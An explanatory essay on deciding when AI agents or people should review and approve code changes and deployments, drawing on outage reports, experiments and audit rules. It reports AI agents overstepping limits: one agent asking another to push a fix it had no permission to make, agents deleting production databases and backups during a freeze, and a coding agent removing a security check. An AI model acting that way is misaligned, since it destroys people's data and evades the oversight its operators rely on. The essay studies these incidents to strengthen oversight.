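He also says the current checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This figure is self-reported, and if the company improved the checks by studying those incidents, it may overstate the share of future bugs they would catch.

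Anthropic divides its code by risk and requires human approval for every change in some codebases. Elsewhere, Claude can approve and merge changes, and people later read a sample weighted toward the riskier ones. At first, a new reviewer agent only posts comments, and a person must approve each change. The security team also tests these agents by trying to get malicious changes past them.

The process also has to control what agents ask of each other. One agent that investigated incidents could read logs, write documents and post messages, but not change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent on Slack, unprompted, and asked it to push a fix. Human review stopped the fix. Clinton concluded that an agent's permissions must account for the other agents it can reach.

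In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Simon Willison asked whether a human reviews every line of Claude Code. Cat Wu replied that a code owner always manually reviews the most critical changes, while Claude fully reviews many changes to the outer layers. Thariq Shihipar said that changes to the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), for example, need approval from its owner.

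The team took more than six months to reach this point. It removed human review from particular files only once the evaluator seemed to catch every problem there. When a change caused an incident, the team added it to the evaluator's test set. An unnoticed vulnerability would not count against the evaluator, so this method works better for visible bugs than for security.

The remaining human review can be light. According to an O'Reilly article that appears to describe the same team, the reviewer skims most changes for obvious problems and breaches of design principles, and assumes that agents have checked whether the code works. For a change to permissions, this would not cover whether the right people have access, which a person is often best placed to judge.

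### When reviewer agents disagree

Adding reviewers can make code less secure if nobody has decided whose objection takes priority. *Too Many Cooks*, published by the application security vendor Contrast Security, describes an experiment in which one agent wrote a function for deleting database records and six others reviewed the code over several rounds.

The first version let anyone delete records. After the security reviewers objected, the coding agent added a login check and restricted the function to administrators. The product requirements reviewer then complained that the specification did not require authentication. This complaint reached the coding agent labeled "high" severity, the same as the earlier security findings, and the agent removed the protection.

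According to Contrast Security, security findings usually call for more code and product findings often call for less, so deleting the disputed code is the easiest way to satisfy a list of objections. The company reports one such failure and doesn't say how often it happens. But the remedy takes little effort. A team can forbid agents from removing a security check in response to a non-security finding, and send the dispute to a person if the reviewers still disagree after two or three rounds.

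In a second experiment, four agents reviewed six specifications before anyone had written code. They found problems in all four specifications with deliberate flaws and in the two that the company considered secure. One of these two described a login token signed with a particular algorithm but did not require the server to reject tokens that named a different algorithm. An attacker can sometimes exploit this to make a server accept a forged token.

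The experiment doesn't fully support Contrast Security's recommendation to review the specification if a team can do only one review. It did not compare the two kinds of review on the same projects, and a sound specification can still lead to faulty code. The agents also raised problems in every specification they saw, so the test can't show whether they would leave a good one alone. Still, correcting a sentence before coding begins takes much less effort than rewriting finished code, and a clear requirement for authentication might have prevented the dispute in the first experiment.

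### Reviewing the session-token change

For the web shop, review should begin with the request to keep customers logged in longer. Somebody with authority over customer accounts has to decide how long a session may last, whether shared computers need a shorter limit, and which events, such as a password change, must end every session. An agent can then look for gaps in the written decision, such as what should happen if a renewal and a logout arrive together, or which signing algorithm the server should accept.

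Before the coding agent starts, the shop should also check its existing login code for faults that the agent might copy. Once the change is ready, a separate evaluator can run the test with simultaneous renewals and logouts on both the old and new versions. If a session survives a logout only in the new version, the change introduced the fault, and the evaluator can repeat the attack to test the repair. The evaluator should also look for other ways to keep or steal a session, and report what an attacker could do with each.

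A person who knows the login system should then read the change and decide whether it may merge, even if the evaluator found nothing. The best agents missed about a quarter of the vulnerabilities in the larger test, and the evaluator can't check code against a rule that nobody wrote down. The reviewer should compare the code with the agreed policy and make sure the coding agent hasn't weakened the logout tests or removed a check to satisfy another reviewer. The change is only a few lines long, so this need not take long.

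## Who should approve deployments and changes that are hard to undo?

After a reviewer approves the code for the session-token change, someone still has to decide when to release it to customers. That decision depends on facts the code doesn't contain. One of the shop's servers may be out for repairs, or another team may be about to release a change to the same database. It may be the last Friday before Christmas, or late at night with nobody awake to respond if logins fail.

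In IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, Spiros Xanthos argues that most of the context a model needs is in the live system and its connections to other systems, and that experienced developers have an intuition for how these behave. His company, Resolve AI, sells AI tools for running such systems, so he has a commercial interest in this claim. An agent with access to the logs could also learn much of this context, but it would have to check them at deployment, because a review done at merge may be days out of date.

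A company that deploys every merge automatically gives up this second decision, which matters little for the dead-code removal but a great deal for the column deletion.

### Changes that a revert can't undo

Database migrations are hard to undo because the data keeps changing after they run. Suppose a migration combines customers' first and last names into one field, and 500 new customers sign up the next day. The team can restore the old code in minutes, but it then has to split 500 names into two parts, which software can't do reliably.

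Many teams use text files to define which servers, databases and networks exist and who can reach them, and a tool changes the live system to match. An edit that appears only to rename a database can make the tool delete it and create an empty one. These tools can usually list what they will create, change and delete before they act. Whoever approves the deployment needs to read that list, because the edited file may not show that anything will be deleted.

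A mistake in the settings can also spread quickly. In October 2025, a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that delivers web content around the world. According to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*, a software bug had disabled the checks that should have stopped the change, and the outage lasted about eight hours. Microsoft blocked further configuration changes and restored the last working version, reloading the servers gradually so that they wouldn't overload. Undoing the change took engineers more than five hours.

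An agent with permission to alter the running system can cause this kind of damage without submitting a change. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database (the one its live system uses) during a code freeze in July 2025. In April 2026, another agent deleted a startup's production database and all its volume backups with a single command in nine seconds. Code review could not have stopped either deletion if the agent never had to wait for a reviewer.

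The cause of a similar incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is disputed. eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* reports a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after the company's Kiro agent deleted and recreated an environment, the set of resources in which software runs. The Stack reports that AWS denied the agent caused the outage, but a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem "without intervention". According to the newsletter Last Week in AWS, the proposed remedy was mandatory peer review of AI-generated changes to production.

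Peer review helps here only if the agent can't act until the review is over. A team can enforce this by giving the agent read-only access to the live system and granting wider permission for one task at a time. The person who grants it should see the exact command, because someone who approves a request to "repair the test environment" may not have meant to approve deleting it.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the reviewer

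Four common safeguards limit the harm when a reviewer, human or AI, approves a bad change: a canary release to a small share of users, automatic rollback if errors or delays exceed a set limit, a feature switch that turns off part of a program without a new deployment, and a backup of the data.

These safeguards work well for many faults in code. Vercel's engineers rolled their site back about twice a week during the trial. The web shop's two high-risk changes are harder cases.

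| Safeguard | Session-token change | Column deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Canary release | Exposes fewer customers, but may not reveal the fault | Fails, because every version of the shop uses the same database |
| Automatic rollback | Restores the old code if something measurable goes wrong | Fails, because the old code returns but the column doesn't |
| Feature switch | Turns off renewal within seconds | Turns off code that uses the column, but can't restore the notes |
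| Backup | Can't make stolen data private again | Can restore the notes if the copy is complete and recent |

A canary release reveals faults that are frequent and visible. Suppose again that one logout in 100,000 fails to end the session. If the canary group logs out 500 times during the trial, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The failure would also produce no error message, so it would not trigger an automatic rollback.

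Rolling back after the column deletion could make matters worse. If the new version of the shop no longer needs the column, it runs normally after the deletion. But if an unrelated error then triggers a rollback, the old version returns, tries to read the missing column and may crash, which would turn a small problem into an outage.

The remaining option is to recover the notes from a backup. If the shop copies its database at two in the morning and the deletion runs at five in the afternoon, restoring the whole copy would erase 15 hours of orders. The team would instead have to extract the old notes and put them back into the live database, without any edits made since the copy. The backup must also be somewhere the agent can't delete it, as the April 2026 case illustrates. Somebody should have practised restoring it too, because teams sometimes discover that a backup is incomplete only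 when they need it.

### Deleting the column in stages

The shop can avoid most of this risk by deleting the column in steps, nearly all of which it can undo. It first deploys a version of its software that neither reads nor writes the column. Once that version has run without trouble and the shop no longer expects to return to an older one, it renames the column. If another program still uses the column, that program will fail, and the team can restore the old name in seconds.

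The waiting period has to be longer than the longest gap between uses. The warehouse report that might read the notes runs once a month, so a week without complaints would be weak evidence that nothing reads them. A report that runs once a year would need a much longer wait, or a search through the other codebases for anything that mentions the column.

After the wait, the team copies the notes to separate storage, tests that it can restore them and runs the deletion. An evaluator agent could approve the earlier steps, because the team can reverse them. The deletion should go to a person who is responsible for the customer data and can find out whether anyone still needs it. That person needs to see the command, the number of records it will affect and the result of the test restoration, but another reading of the script would add little.

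This procedure takes weeks, and the copy also needs a deletion date because it contains personal information. If nobody has time for this, it is usually better to leave the unused column in place, unless privacy rules require the shop to delete the notes.

### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

Staged release and rollback are least useful against a fault that causes no trouble until long after deployment. On 12 November 2026, such a fault cut off email for many Microsoft 365 users. Exchange Online, the email service, was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes.

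Microsoft (2026) traced the outage, in its report of 20 November, to a hidden defect in the Windows software on its network gateways, the servers through which users' requests reach Exchange Online. The defect came with a fix in July. It caused lock contention, in which parts of a program have to wait for each other to finish using the same resource. Under heavy load, this used up a server's processing power and memory until the server stopped responding.

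Microsoft had released the July fix gradually over several weeks, and the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without affecting users, according to Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The company's load tests had missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores.

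Three ordinary conditions then coincided. Planned maintenance had taken nearly 14 per cent of gateway capacity out of service, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the gateways that Exchange Online used, and North America reached its busiest hours. (Microsoft's preliminary report had blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated issue.) Microsoft says the system would have handled all three without the defect.

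When servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the ones that still worked. If 100 servers share traffic equally and 14 fail, each of the others carries 16 per cent more than usual. If 20 more fail, each of the remaining 66 carries 52 per cent more than usual, which makes another failure more likely. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

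Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, quotes Lamanna's explanation that rollback, staged release and feature switches "were unable to quickly revert the change" because it was several months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier behaviour, then take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use.

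Some of the preparation limited the harm. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier by moving to another gateway. Exchange Online held undelivered messages, and Microsoft extended the period for retrying them from 24 to 48 hours. The company found no permanently lost business messages.

Nobody who approved the fix in July could have known what would happen on 12 November, but an approver who knew the live system could have asked whether the load tests included the newer machines. Nothing in the code or the passing tests would have prompted that question. After the deployment, the best protection would have been a firmer limit on how far a failure could spread. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to divide its gateway capacity and make its failure zones smaller.

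Staged release also slows fixes in an emergency. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that in a separate incident, Microsoft took five to six days to deploy an urgent fix worldwide. The company wants to deploy urgent security fixes safely within an hour of detecting a problem. Someone therefore needs the authority to shorten the stages when waiting would do more harm than a faulty fix.

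*Microsoft Outage Explained* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI", so it isn't evidence that AI-written code is less reliable. Woodruff fears that developers who can't keep up with AI-written code will let more such faults through, but he acknowledges that he can't point to an outage caused by AI-written code. The outage does show that several weeks without problems after a deployment, or after a team starts auto-approval, don't rule out a serious fault.

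### Amazon's outages and the reported sign-off rule

Requiring a more senior person's approval is a common response to failed deployments. Amazon reportedly responded this way in March 2026, after its shopping site failed several times in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four severe incidents, including a six-hour outage in which shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon blamed an outage that month on "a software code deployment".

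The Financial Times obtained a briefing for an internal Amazon meeting about the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the briefing, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that the failures affected a large part of the system. The briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. Roytburg adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing and reported that the reference to AI had been deleted before the meeting.

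Under the reported rule, junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon already had ordinary code review, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, so the rule added a separate approval based on whether AI was used and the engineer's rank.

Amazon disputes much of this in a public statement. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements are false. In the one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames the engineering team's error and its own systems, which let the error affect more than it should have. Amazon doesn't say which outage this was, so it would be wrong to blame AI for the six-hour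 one.

Both sides agree that the site failed repeatedly, that Amazon held a meeting to review the failures, and that an AI tool gave an engineer bad advice before one of them. They disagree about whether AI-assisted changes contributed to a longer series of incidents and whether the sign-off rule exists. Managers may have planned a rule that the company never adopted, which would explain both the reported email and the denial, but neither account shows whether this happened.

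None of these reports compares outages before and after the supposed rule, so there is no evidence that it made the site more reliable. To find out, Amazon would have to compare incidents per deployment over several months and allow for anything else it changed at the same time. It would also have to measure how much of senior engineers' time the reviews take, since they can read only so many changes carefully.

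The rule might not have prevented the one outage that Amazon links to an AI tool. A person made the mistake after reading bad advice, and it is unclear whether that would have counted as an AI-assisted change under the rule. A senior engineer might have caught the error or trusted the same wiki. Better limits on how far a single mistake could spread would have helped no matter who made it.

Another reported measure is easier to defend because it would select changes for extra scrutiny by the harm they could do. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to deployments affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site, according to internal documents that Roytburg cites from CNBC. Senior engineers would not have to review a junior engineer's AI-assisted correction to a help page, but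 someone would still have to check a senior engineer's own change to the checkout.

### When rules require a person

Laws and audit standards can restrict who approves a change, even if the team considers it safe. Many of them rest on separation of duties, the principle that no one person should be able to both make a sensitive change and deploy it. It guards against fraud as well as error. Without it, a developer at the web shop could alter the refund code to send money to their own account.

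When an agent approves a deployment, two separate accounts don't always mean two independent parties. If a developer controls both the coding agent and the evaluator's instructions, the evaluator's approval may be little more than the developer approving their own work. GitHub's rule against approving your own deployment doesn't solve this, because it doesn't account for who configured the approver.

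Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes the management of companies listed in the United States responsible for "an adequate internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting". The section doesn't mention code review or require a person to approve each change. But software often calculates the figures in a company's accounts, so auditors examine how the company controls changes to that software and who can deploy them. COSO, the control framework that most of these companies use, lets management choose other controls where separating duties isn't practical.

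An agent's approval could therefore be part of an acceptable control, but the company would have to convince its auditor that developers can't influence the agent's decision or deploy without its approval. The chief executive and chief financial officer must still personally certify the company's financial reports. Meta avoids the question by excluding code covered by the Act from RADAR's automated approval. Other companies would be wise to do the same until auditors have more experience with such systems.

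The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data, and card companies and banks enforce it through contracts. Under requirement 6.2.3.1 of version 4.0.1, published in 2024, code that goes through manual review must be "reviewed by individuals other than the originating code author" and "reviewed and approved by management prior to release". An agent is neither an individual in the ordinary sense nor management, so its approval alone can't satisfy this requirement.

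However, the requirement applies only if the organisation reviews code manually. The broader rule, 6.2.3, requires a review for vulnerabilities before release but doesn't specify that a person must do it, so an automated review may satisfy it. Requirement 6.5.1 also requires "documented change approval by authorized parties" before a change goes into production, but doesn't specify whether software can be an authorised party. A company that relies on an agent's approval therefore depends on its assessor's interpretation. Having a named person approve the deployment would avoid a dispute over this.

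The standard also requires organisations to separate roles between production and the environments where they develop and test software. An agent that writes payment code and can deploy it without anyone else's approval would defeat the purpose of this rule, even if it reviewed its own work well.

SOC 2 security audits are more flexible about who approves changes. Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under criterion CC8.1, the company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes". The criterion doesn't specify who must approve them, so an agent could do so under a suitable policy.

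The auditor also checks whether the company follows the controls it has described. If the web shop's policy requires a second engineer to approve every change, an agent's approval breaks that policy even though CC8.1 might allow it. The shop would have to rewrite the policy before turning on auto-approval. It would also need to keep evidence of how the control worked, including which version of the agent approved each change, what instructions it had, who could edit those instructions and who was responsible for auto-approval.

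## How can a team choose the reviewer for a given change?

Where no law, contract or audit standard settles who must approve a change, a team can compare the damage a reviewer is likely to prevent with the cost of the review. The comparison needs five numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the change contains a serious defect
- *L*, the loss if that defect reaches users
- *a*, the share of such defects that the evaluator agent catches
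- *h*, the share of the agent's misses that a person catches
- *c*, the cost of the person's time and of the delay to the change

With no review, a change causes an average loss of *pL*. The agent catches a share *a* of the defects, which reduces the average loss to *p*(1 − *a*)*L*. A person who then reads the change catches a share *h* of what remains. The team should therefore add a person when

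*p*(1 − *a*)*hL* > *c*

The agent has to be worth its cost too. It saves *paL*, but the team pays to run it and spends time on its false alarms. If *r* is the running cost, *f* the average number of false alarms per review and *w* the cost of dealing with one, the team should use the agent when

*paL* > *r* + *fw*

If a person will read the change anyway, the agent's saving includes only the defects that the person would have missed.

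Bhati proposes a more general formula for deciding how an agent should carry out a task. It takes the expected value of the finished work and subtracts weighted amounts for money, human attention and expected losses from failure. Each company sets its own weights. Counting attention separately from money makes sense because a team can't always hire another reviewer at short notice. A team that is short of reviewers can rank its changes by how much each hour of human reading would save, then review them in that order until its reviewers have no time left.

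### The rule applied to the web shop

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the shop's agent catches 60 per cent of serious defects (*a* = 0.6) and a person catches 30 per cent of the rest (*h* = 0.3). Reading the dead-code removal takes ten minutes and costs $20, including the cost of a short delay. Reading the session-token change properly costs $200.

| | Dead-code removal | Session-token change |
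|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious defect (*p*) | 0.2% | 3% |
| Loss if it ships (*L*) | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Average loss without review | $10 | $15,000 |
| Saved by the agent | $6 | $9,000 |
| Further saving from a person | $1.20 | $1,800 |
| Cost of the person (*c*) | $20 | $200 |

For the dead code, a human reviewer saves 0.002 × 0.4 × 0.3 × $5,000 = $1.20, less than the $20 cost of reading it. For the session-token change, the reviewer saves 0.03 × 0.4 × 0.3 × $500,000 = $1,800, nine times the cost of reading that change.

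Suppose the reviewer of the session-token change is overloaded and catches only 5 per cent of the agent's misses. The saving falls to $300, which still exceeds the $200 cost of the review. But if a long queue raised the cost of delay by another $150, the shop would skip the human review under the rule. It would be better to give the reviewer more time, since raising *h* from 0.05 back to 0.3 is worth $1,500 on this change alone. The shop can find some of that time by no longer asking anyone to read dead-code removals.

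Having the agent review the dead code saves barely more than it costs. If a review costs $3 to run, and one in ten raises a false alarm that takes $25 of somebody's time, the average cost is $5.50 per review, against a saving of $6. A fault-seeking prompt that doubled the false alarms would raise the cost to $8, so it would have to catch more than 80 per cent of serious defects to be worthwhile.

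For the shop's third change, the column deletion, *h* depends heavily on who reviews it. The likely defect is that another program still uses the column, and an agent that can't see that program might catch this only 10 per cent of the time. Suppose *p* is 5 per cent and *L* is $20,000. If the person who set up the warehouse report would catch 60 per cent of what the agent misses, asking that person saves $540. A colleague who has never worked on the warehouse system might catch 5 per cent, which saves $45.

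### Estimating the numbers

A team can roughly estimate *p* from incident records or a risk score. The 0.2 per cent in the example is close to the share of all changes at Meta that cause an outage, so it is probably too high for dead code.

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues gives a starting point for estimating *a* and *h*. The best agent found 71.9 per cent of the known bugs, people had found 50 per cent, and together they found 82.1 per cent. People therefore caught 10.2 of the 28.1 percentage points that the agent missed, which makes *h* about 36 per cent. But people's share was 50 per cent because the researchers took half of the bugs from human reviews. If people caught only 20 per cent of all bugs before the merge, and the agent's detection rates for the bugs people caught and the bugs they missed stayed the same, *h* would be about 12 per cent.

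The human reviewers in the benchmark did better than agents on problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse on severe bugs. The rule concerns serious defects, so the overall figure may overstate how well human reviewers do on them.

A finding also doesn't prevent a defect if the author ignores it. According to *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), 60 per cent of valid human comments on GitHub led to changes in the code, compared with 0.9 to 19.2 per cent of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. Those tools are now old, and authors may be more likely to act on a warning about a serious defect than on an average comment. Still, a team should count a defect as caught only when somebody has fixed it. If the agent finds 60 per cent of defects and authors fix half of those, *a* is 0.3.

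*h* does not stay constant either. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes in public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later part. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so a general move toward leniency doesn't explain the trend, although better code from the agents might. The researchers recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals.

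### What the rule leaves out

Teams often don't know *p*, particularly for a kind of change they have never made before. They can instead calculate how large *p* would have to be to justify human review. For the session-token change, the answer is $200 ÷ (0.4 × 0.3 × $500,000), or about 0.33 per cent. To skip human review, the shop needs only a reason to believe that the chance of a serious defect is below one in 300. If nobody can give such a reason, a person should read the change.

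The same reasoning can justify a fixed requirement for a whole category of changes, such as those that connect the shop to a new payment company, until the team has enough experience to estimate *p*. A fixed requirement also prevents an author, human or AI, from lowering the estimate with a reassuring description.

Averages are a poor guide to very large losses. A 10 per cent chance of losing $10,000 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million both average $1,000, so under the rule a person's review is worth $120 in either case. The shop could pay for the smaller loss out of a month's profit, but the larger one would put it out of business. The shop can reasonably require a person to review any change that could cause a loss it would not survive, whatever the average.

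Losses can also arrive together, because an agent that always misses one kind of fault may approve it in dozens of changes before anyone notices. The company's estimate of *L* may also leave out harm that it never pays for, such as the trouble a customer has after a stranger reads their orders. Human review only partly addresses these problems. With *h* at 0.3, the person still lets through 70 per cent of what the agent missed, so a very large *L* is also a reason to limit how far a failure can spread.

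The formula also omits accountability. A customer or regulator may want a named person to answer for a change even if that person is unlikely to find a defect. This can justify always requiring human review, provided the reviewer has the time and knowledge to reject the change. If the only concern is that somebody answers for the outcome, a named owner for a whole category of routine changes may be enough.

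The value of what developers learn by reviewing is harder to estimate. If developers get worse at reviewing when they do less of it, as Agarwal and colleagues suspect, skipping human review this year would lower *h* next year. The evidence for this is thin. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases its discussion of fading skills on a 1983 paper about industrial automation and acknowledges that applying it to code review is an analogy.

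Agents' comments are unlikely to replace what people learn from each other in review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that over 95 per cent of agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, whereas people also used review to understand changes, discuss tests and share knowledge. But human review may already teach less than it did. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62 per cent of respondents said their review conversations felt less like mentoring than before AI-assisted coding. Forty-three per cent agreed that review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, while 38 per cent disagreed.

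Having a developer read the dead-code removal costs about $19 more than it saves, so what the developer learns would have to be worth about that much to make up the difference. That is plausible for a new developer but unlikely for one who has already read a thousand changes. A team that values learning could require each developer to read a few changes a month in every part of the code they may have to repair, and let the other routine changes merge unread.

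### The order of agent and human review

The rule assumes that the agent reviews first, which is also what developers tend to expect and prefer. Respondents quoted in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* expected AI to filter out common defects before a person looked at the change. When Newman and colleagues asked which of 14 practices helped most with the burden of review, the most popular answer was having the author check the change before submitting it, with or without an AI tool. Both findings are opinions about what helps, not measurements.

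Anthropic advises teams that use Claude to have an agent review a change first, then leave the decision to a code owner, who must be a person. It also advises them to keep code owners' credentials away from agents, since an agent that had them could approve a change in the owner's name. The main advantage of having the agent go first is that the author can fix the problems it finds before the human reviewer spends time on the code.

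A team can also have a person review the plan and an agent review the code. In Anthropic's example, an insurer's website has a panel that shows the status of a claim. The plan requires the panel to cache its results because an older system behind it accepts only 50 requests a second. The agent compares the code with the plan and finds that the panel sends a new request every time it redraws. A reviewer who saw only the edited lines would have no reason to object.

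Reviewing the plan can lower *p*, because a person can correct a bad decision before anyone implements it. It can also raise *a*, because the agent can recognise code that breaks a stated requirement. It takes less time than reading the code, since a plan may fit on one page. One engineering manager interviewed by Newman and colleagues asks developers to submit a plan with each change, explaining the design and the reasons for it.

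A sound plan can still lead to faulty code, and Anthropic's guidance keeps human approval of the code as well. A team could skip this code review for moderate-risk changes if, after the plan review, it expects the code review to save less than it costs.

The person and the agent can also review the code independently and then combine their findings. The combined detection rate of 82.1 per cent in Yang and colleagues' benchmark applies to this arrangement, because the human reviewers had not seen Claude Opus 5's findings. The person spends more time this way, because they also work on defects the agent would have found anyway, but the extra time is worthwhile for the session-token change.

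### Does seeing the agent's findings first help?

A reviewer who starts from a list of findings may check the flagged lines and neglect the rest of the code. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested for it in a controlled experiment with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024).

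The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, from duplicated code to logic errors. Some developers reviewed a program without help, and others started from a review written by GPT-4. A third group received a review that listed every planted problem, and the researchers told them an AI tool had written it. Each group produced 24 reviews.

Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89 per cent of its findings and reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 for those without help, but the extra findings were mostly minor. Both groups found a median of half the planted problems. GPT-4's reviews had already listed an average of 42 per cent of them, so the developers who used those reviews added very little of their own. If they had searched the rest of the code as well as the unaided group did, and had not tended to miss the same problems as GPT-4, they would have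 found about 70 per cent of the planted problems.

The developers who started from GPT-4's findings also kept their comments close to the lines it had flagged. Across all their reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided developers. Nobody saved a significant amount of time, including the group with the complete list, because they had to check each finding against the code.

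The experiment is good evidence that an agent's findings direct a reviewer's attention, but weaker evidence about how many defects reviewers miss. The odds of finding a planted problem were almost identical with and without GPT-4's review, but with so few reviews, the true odds with it could plausibly be anywhere from half to double the odds without it. The developers also read whole programs of 75 to 528 lines rather than changes to a large system, and most of the planted problems affected the quality of the code without making it fail.

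Current agents are much better than GPT-4, and developers now say that they help. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78 per cent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 per cent said it had made them faster. Either the tools now save time or reviewers feel faster than they are, and we can't tell which from a survey. Yet 46 per cent of respondents also worried at least half of the time that their own review was inadequate after relying on AI, and overreliance was the only major difficulty for which the developers had no strategy.

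For high-risk changes, it makes sense to follow Tufano and colleagues' suggestion that the reviewer submit comments before seeing the agent's findings. For other changes, the agent can send its findings to the author, and the reviewer can then read the corrected code without seeing those findings. The reviewer will still know that an agent has checked the change and may therefore read less carefully, especially when busy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study of automation bias under time pressure, but the study was of pathologists examining tissue samples, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in code review.

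### Testing the reviewers with planted defects

A team can measure *a* and *h* on its own code by planting defects. Yang and colleagues recommend that each team build a benchmark from bugs it has already fixed. The team gives the agent the changes that introduced those bugs, records which bugs the agent misses, and passes the changes containing them to people who haven't seen them. The team should also include correct changes to count false alarms.

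Reviewers may read more carefully if they know which changes are part of the test, so the team can tell them that it sometimes plants defects, but not when. It can also set up the codebase so that changes with planted defects can't merge, even if everyone approves them.

Small tests give only rough estimates. If the agent catches 30 of 50 planted defects, the true share could be from 46 to 72 per cent. If people then catch 6 of the remaining 20, *h* could be from about 15 to 52 per cent. For the session-token change, with the other numbers as before, a human reviewer would save between roughly $900 and $3,100. The shop would choose a human reviewer at either end of that range, so it doesn't need a larger test for this change. It would need one for changes whose expected saving is close to the cost.

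### Rereading, withdrawal and retesting

Unlike planting defects, rereading a random sample of auto-approved changes can show whether changes are reaching the right reviewer. A sample of 100 dead-code removals would probably contain no serious defect, but it could easily reveal that one in twenty also edits code that is still in use. The shop's estimate of *p* would then be wrong for the whole category.

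The team should also decide in advance what will end auto-approval. In the web shop example, the agent misses a serious defect in 0.08 per cent of dead-code removals. A thousand removals would cause 0.8 failures on average, so one failure is no reason to doubt the estimates. If the estimates are right, three or more would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. But after a serious incident, the team should suspend auto-approval for that category without waiting for statistical evidence, because a few weeks of extra reading is a small burden compared with another such incident.

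During the suspension, the team can find out which number was wrong. The classifier may have let in a change that didn't belong in the category, the agent may have missed a defect it should have caught, or the damage may have been greater than expected. If the agent missed the defect, the team can restore auto-approval once the agent catches the same defect and several variations planted in other code. Bhati recommends continuously updating the policy based on rollbacks, reviewers' corrections and defects that reach users. Under Anthropic's guidance, the technical lead rates the agent's findings once a month and compares the defects caught before the merge with those that reached users.

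A team needs to test each new model, even if it scores better overall. Yang and colleagues found that after some upgrades, the newer model missed up to 8.9 per cent of the bugs in the benchmark that the older one had caught. Running costs can also change. Reviews in Anthropic's Claude Code cost much more with Opus 5, which started an average of nine helper agents per review, than with Opus 4.8, which started one in about every ten reviews.

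If a new model raised *a* from 0.6 to 0.8, human review of the session-token change would be worth $900 instead of $1,800, still well above its cost. This assumes *h* stays at 0.3, but the team would have to measure it again because defects that a better agent still misses may also be harder for people to find.
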